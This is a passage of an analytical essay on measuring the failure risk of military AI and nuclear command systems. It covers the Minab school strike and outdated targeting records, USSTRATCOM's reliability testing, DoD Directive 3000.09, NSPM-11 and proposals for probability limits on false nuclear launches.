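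Press accounts also describe several missed chances to catch the error. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026) summarises a US media report from September that cites US officials on the history of the record. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. Intelligence analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but noted them in a system that was not connected to the main military database. Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir, which supplies Maven, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence.

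The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) gives a different account, citing three sources who spoke to CNN. They described alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform and repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, which officials ignored for "expediency". The two accounts may concern different systems or different staff. If both are right, some people relied on the software to warn them while others dismissed the warnings they got.

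The error resembles concept shift, because the record stayed the same while the correct answer changed. A test of the targeting software might have missed it. If evaluators had used the same database to judge the software's answers, they would have counted the school as a correct target. Extra safeguards that relied on that database would also have added little, because an officer who compared the coordinates with the record would have found that they matched.

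The public can't calculate a failure rate from this case because nobody has published how many targets in the campaign rested on old records, or how often staff checked those records against recent images. The Pentagon could, however, measure part of the risk without predicting the course of a war. If reviewers compared 300 randomly chosen old records with new images and found no change of use, they could be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of such records had become wrong. If they found several changes, commanders would know before the next campaign that old records need a fresh check. The result would go out of date as buildings changed, so reviewers would have to repeat the comparison.

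### How the US tests nuclear command

Planners of nuclear war already use failure probabilities, though for a different purpose. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, examines an instruction that US Strategic Command, which controls US nuclear forces, issued in June 2020. His organisation, the Nautilus Institute, obtained it through a freedom of information request. The instruction covers the testing of nuclear weapon systems, and planners use the results to calculate the probability that a weapon arrives at its target:

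P(arrival) = P(survives until launch) × P(weapon works) × P(gets through defences) × P(does not hit terrain on the way)

The instruction defines the second factor, weapon system reliability, for given mission conditions "excluding the effects of enemy action". The factors for survival and defences cover those effects. This separates what testers can measure in peacetime from what depends on an opponent. But a missile that survives a nearby explosion with damaged electronics fits neither category well, and multiplying the factors would then overstate the probability of arrival.

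The armed services also test for drift in reliability. They first run enough tests to estimate reliability with a stated precision. In later years, they run enough to detect, at a stated confidence level, a drop of more than a set amount since the year before. Over time, the tested weapons should form a random sample of the deployed force. The censors removed the thresholds and confidence levels, so outsiders can't judge whether the services run enough tests.

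Where possible, a test should run from a practice launch order to the weapon's release. Where this is impractical, the services may divide a mission into phases and score each one independently. But phased tests can miss a condition that affects several phases at once, such as a damaged communications network that delays an order and leaves the crew less time to act.

A separate figure covers the people and communications in the chain of command. It is the probability that crews receive a valid order and do everything needed to launch in time. Hayes says the services report this figure but leave it out of the weapon's reliability. If a missile works 90% of the time and its crew receives and carries out the order 85% of the time, he puts the combined probability at 76.5%, well below the 90% that planners would use. His multiplication also assumes that the two probabilities are independent.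 Without that assumption, the combined figure could be anywhere from 75% to 85%.

The instruction sets a simpler standard for the radio links between airborne command posts and missile launch sites, grading them by how often they worked over the past 12 months. A rate of 99% is fully satisfactory, and less than 96% is unacceptable. These rates come from peacetime exercises. Hayes cites a 1987 analysis by Ashton Carter, later US Secretary of Defense, who argued that nobody can give one meaningful probability that the network will connect in a nuclear war. Explosions would disrupt radio signals, aircraft would move in and out of range, and generators would run out of fuel, so the probability would change from minute to minute. Crews would also improvise, but practising this realistically would undermine the strict procedures that prevent unauthorised launches.

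In 2019, General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, told Congress that he had not lost contact with the nuclear force once in 27 months. He added that he could not really explain why the system worked so well, because engineers had built it 50 years earlier with different pathways and structures. His record was good evidence of the system's reliability in peacetime, but not under nuclear attack, because no such attack occurred in those months.

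Hayes finds no measures for AI in the instruction, such as its false alarm rate or its accuracy when someone manipulates its inputs, though he notes that Strategic Command may have revised the text since 2020. He also worries that precise-looking figures could make a president more willing to use nuclear weapons. That is speculative, but he is convincing on the narrower point that a percentage from peacetime tests can hide how little anyone knows about performance in war.

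These figures describe whether weapons would work when a president orders their use. Saltini and Pan want to limit a different probability, that of a launch nobody should have ordered. The two goals can conflict. A crew that responds to every apparently valid order within seconds would score well on the existing measure but would be a poor safeguard against a false order.

### Rules without numbers

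The main US policy on weapons that select and attack targets by themselves is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Its purpose is to minimise the probability and consequences of failures that lead to unintended attacks. It defines minimising as reducing them to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", but does not give a level. The under secretary for research and engineering must oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. Outsiders have little way to find out what those thresholds are. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons.

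The directive also covers changed conditions. A weapon must complete its attack within a period, an area and other limits that match its commander's intentions, or else stop or ask an operator. These limits work much like an operational design domain. Weapons that need senior approval must go through that review again if their intended environment, their targets or the enemy's expected countermeasures change substantially. Before such a weapon enters service, officials must also confirm that somebody will monitor changes in its surroundings, input data and use. Testers must show that engineers can reprogram it quickly. However, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review when military need is urgent, which is also when a weapon is most likely to enter unfamiliar conditions.

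The directive uses one definition of failure for both distribution shift and attack. Its list of causes runs from human error and software mistakes to jamming, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". Treating them together makes sense for a designer, who has to prevent unintended attacks whatever the cause, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to set a probability target. Suppose a drone misidentifies one vehicle in 1,000 in fog and one in five when the enemy uses decoys. Its overall failure rate depends almost entirely on how many decoys the enemy sets out. Testers could promise the first figure for fog, but they would need a separate assessment, with people playing the enemy, for the second.

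An enemy may even aim to cause the failure. In a letter about the directive, US Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would prevent foreign manipulation designed to make autonomous weapons hit friendly forces or civilians. The Pentagon could not answer him with a rate of accidental errors from past operations.

The directive also leaves out systems that are not weapons, so it probably does not cover software that only recommends targets for people to approve, as Maven reportedly did at Minab. *Defining Autonomy*, from the policy institute CSIS, discusses treating the whole chain from detection to attack as a weapon system, which would require a new definition. That broader definition would also help with safety targets, because a failure rate for the missile alone does not account for a wrong entry in a database.

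In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the 2023 directive within 90 days and to review it every year. The memorandum is meant to speed up the adoption of AI, and it calls for standard methods of testing AI for national security. It defines reliability as performing without failure "under given conditions", and robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended conditions. These definitions separate tested conditions from shifted ones more clearly than the directive does. The memorandum also defines AI security separately, but its definition of robustness covers both bad weather and a deceptive enemy, and it sets no minimum for either.

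British policy takes a similar approach. JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI, puts into practice principles from 2022. Those principles require AI systems to perform within acceptable limits and officials to keep testing those limits, particularly when a system enters a new context, but they do not specify what an acceptable limit is.

It is reasonable not to set one number for all weapons, because the consequences of a delay or a mistake are very different for a defensive gun on a ship under missile attack and a drone over a city. A single limit would be too strict for one or too lax for the other. This is an argument for setting limits by weapon and condition, which armed forces could keep secret if publishing them would help an enemy.

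### If nobody can calculate the risk

Saltini and Pan expect the objection that their number can't be confirmed. They write that countries may well discover that they can't confidently quantify the risk of AI in nuclear command, or that the lowest achievable risk is still unacceptable. They think the effort would still be worthwhile, because it would show that promises of human control are inadequate.

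This reply is strongest if analysts are free to report that they failed. An event tree always produces a number once someone fills in the branches, and officials may prefer a small number to an admission of ignorance. Stevens saw such unsupported numbers in nuclear weapon safety and kept probabilities out of his department's analyses.

Reporting a range would make this harder to hide. If three safeguards each fail 1% of the time and nothing is known about how their failures relate, all three could fail together in as many as one in a hundred false alarms, but the same test results are also compatible with one in a million. At the higher rate, the proposed limit would allow one false alarm in 100,000 years. A government would then know that further tests of each safeguard are nearly useless, and that it should study what could make them fail together.

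Saltini and Pan also suggest a goal that requires less knowledge, which is that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear use. Analysts could run the old and new command systems, with their crews, through the same simulated false alarms, such as the random 2s of 1980, the sunlight of 1983 and a false warning in the middle of a crisis. If crews with AI support accepted more false warnings in any of these conditions, the new system would fail the comparison, however rare the condition. Passing would be weaker evidence, because the AI could still report nonexistent threats of a kind the simulations didn't include.
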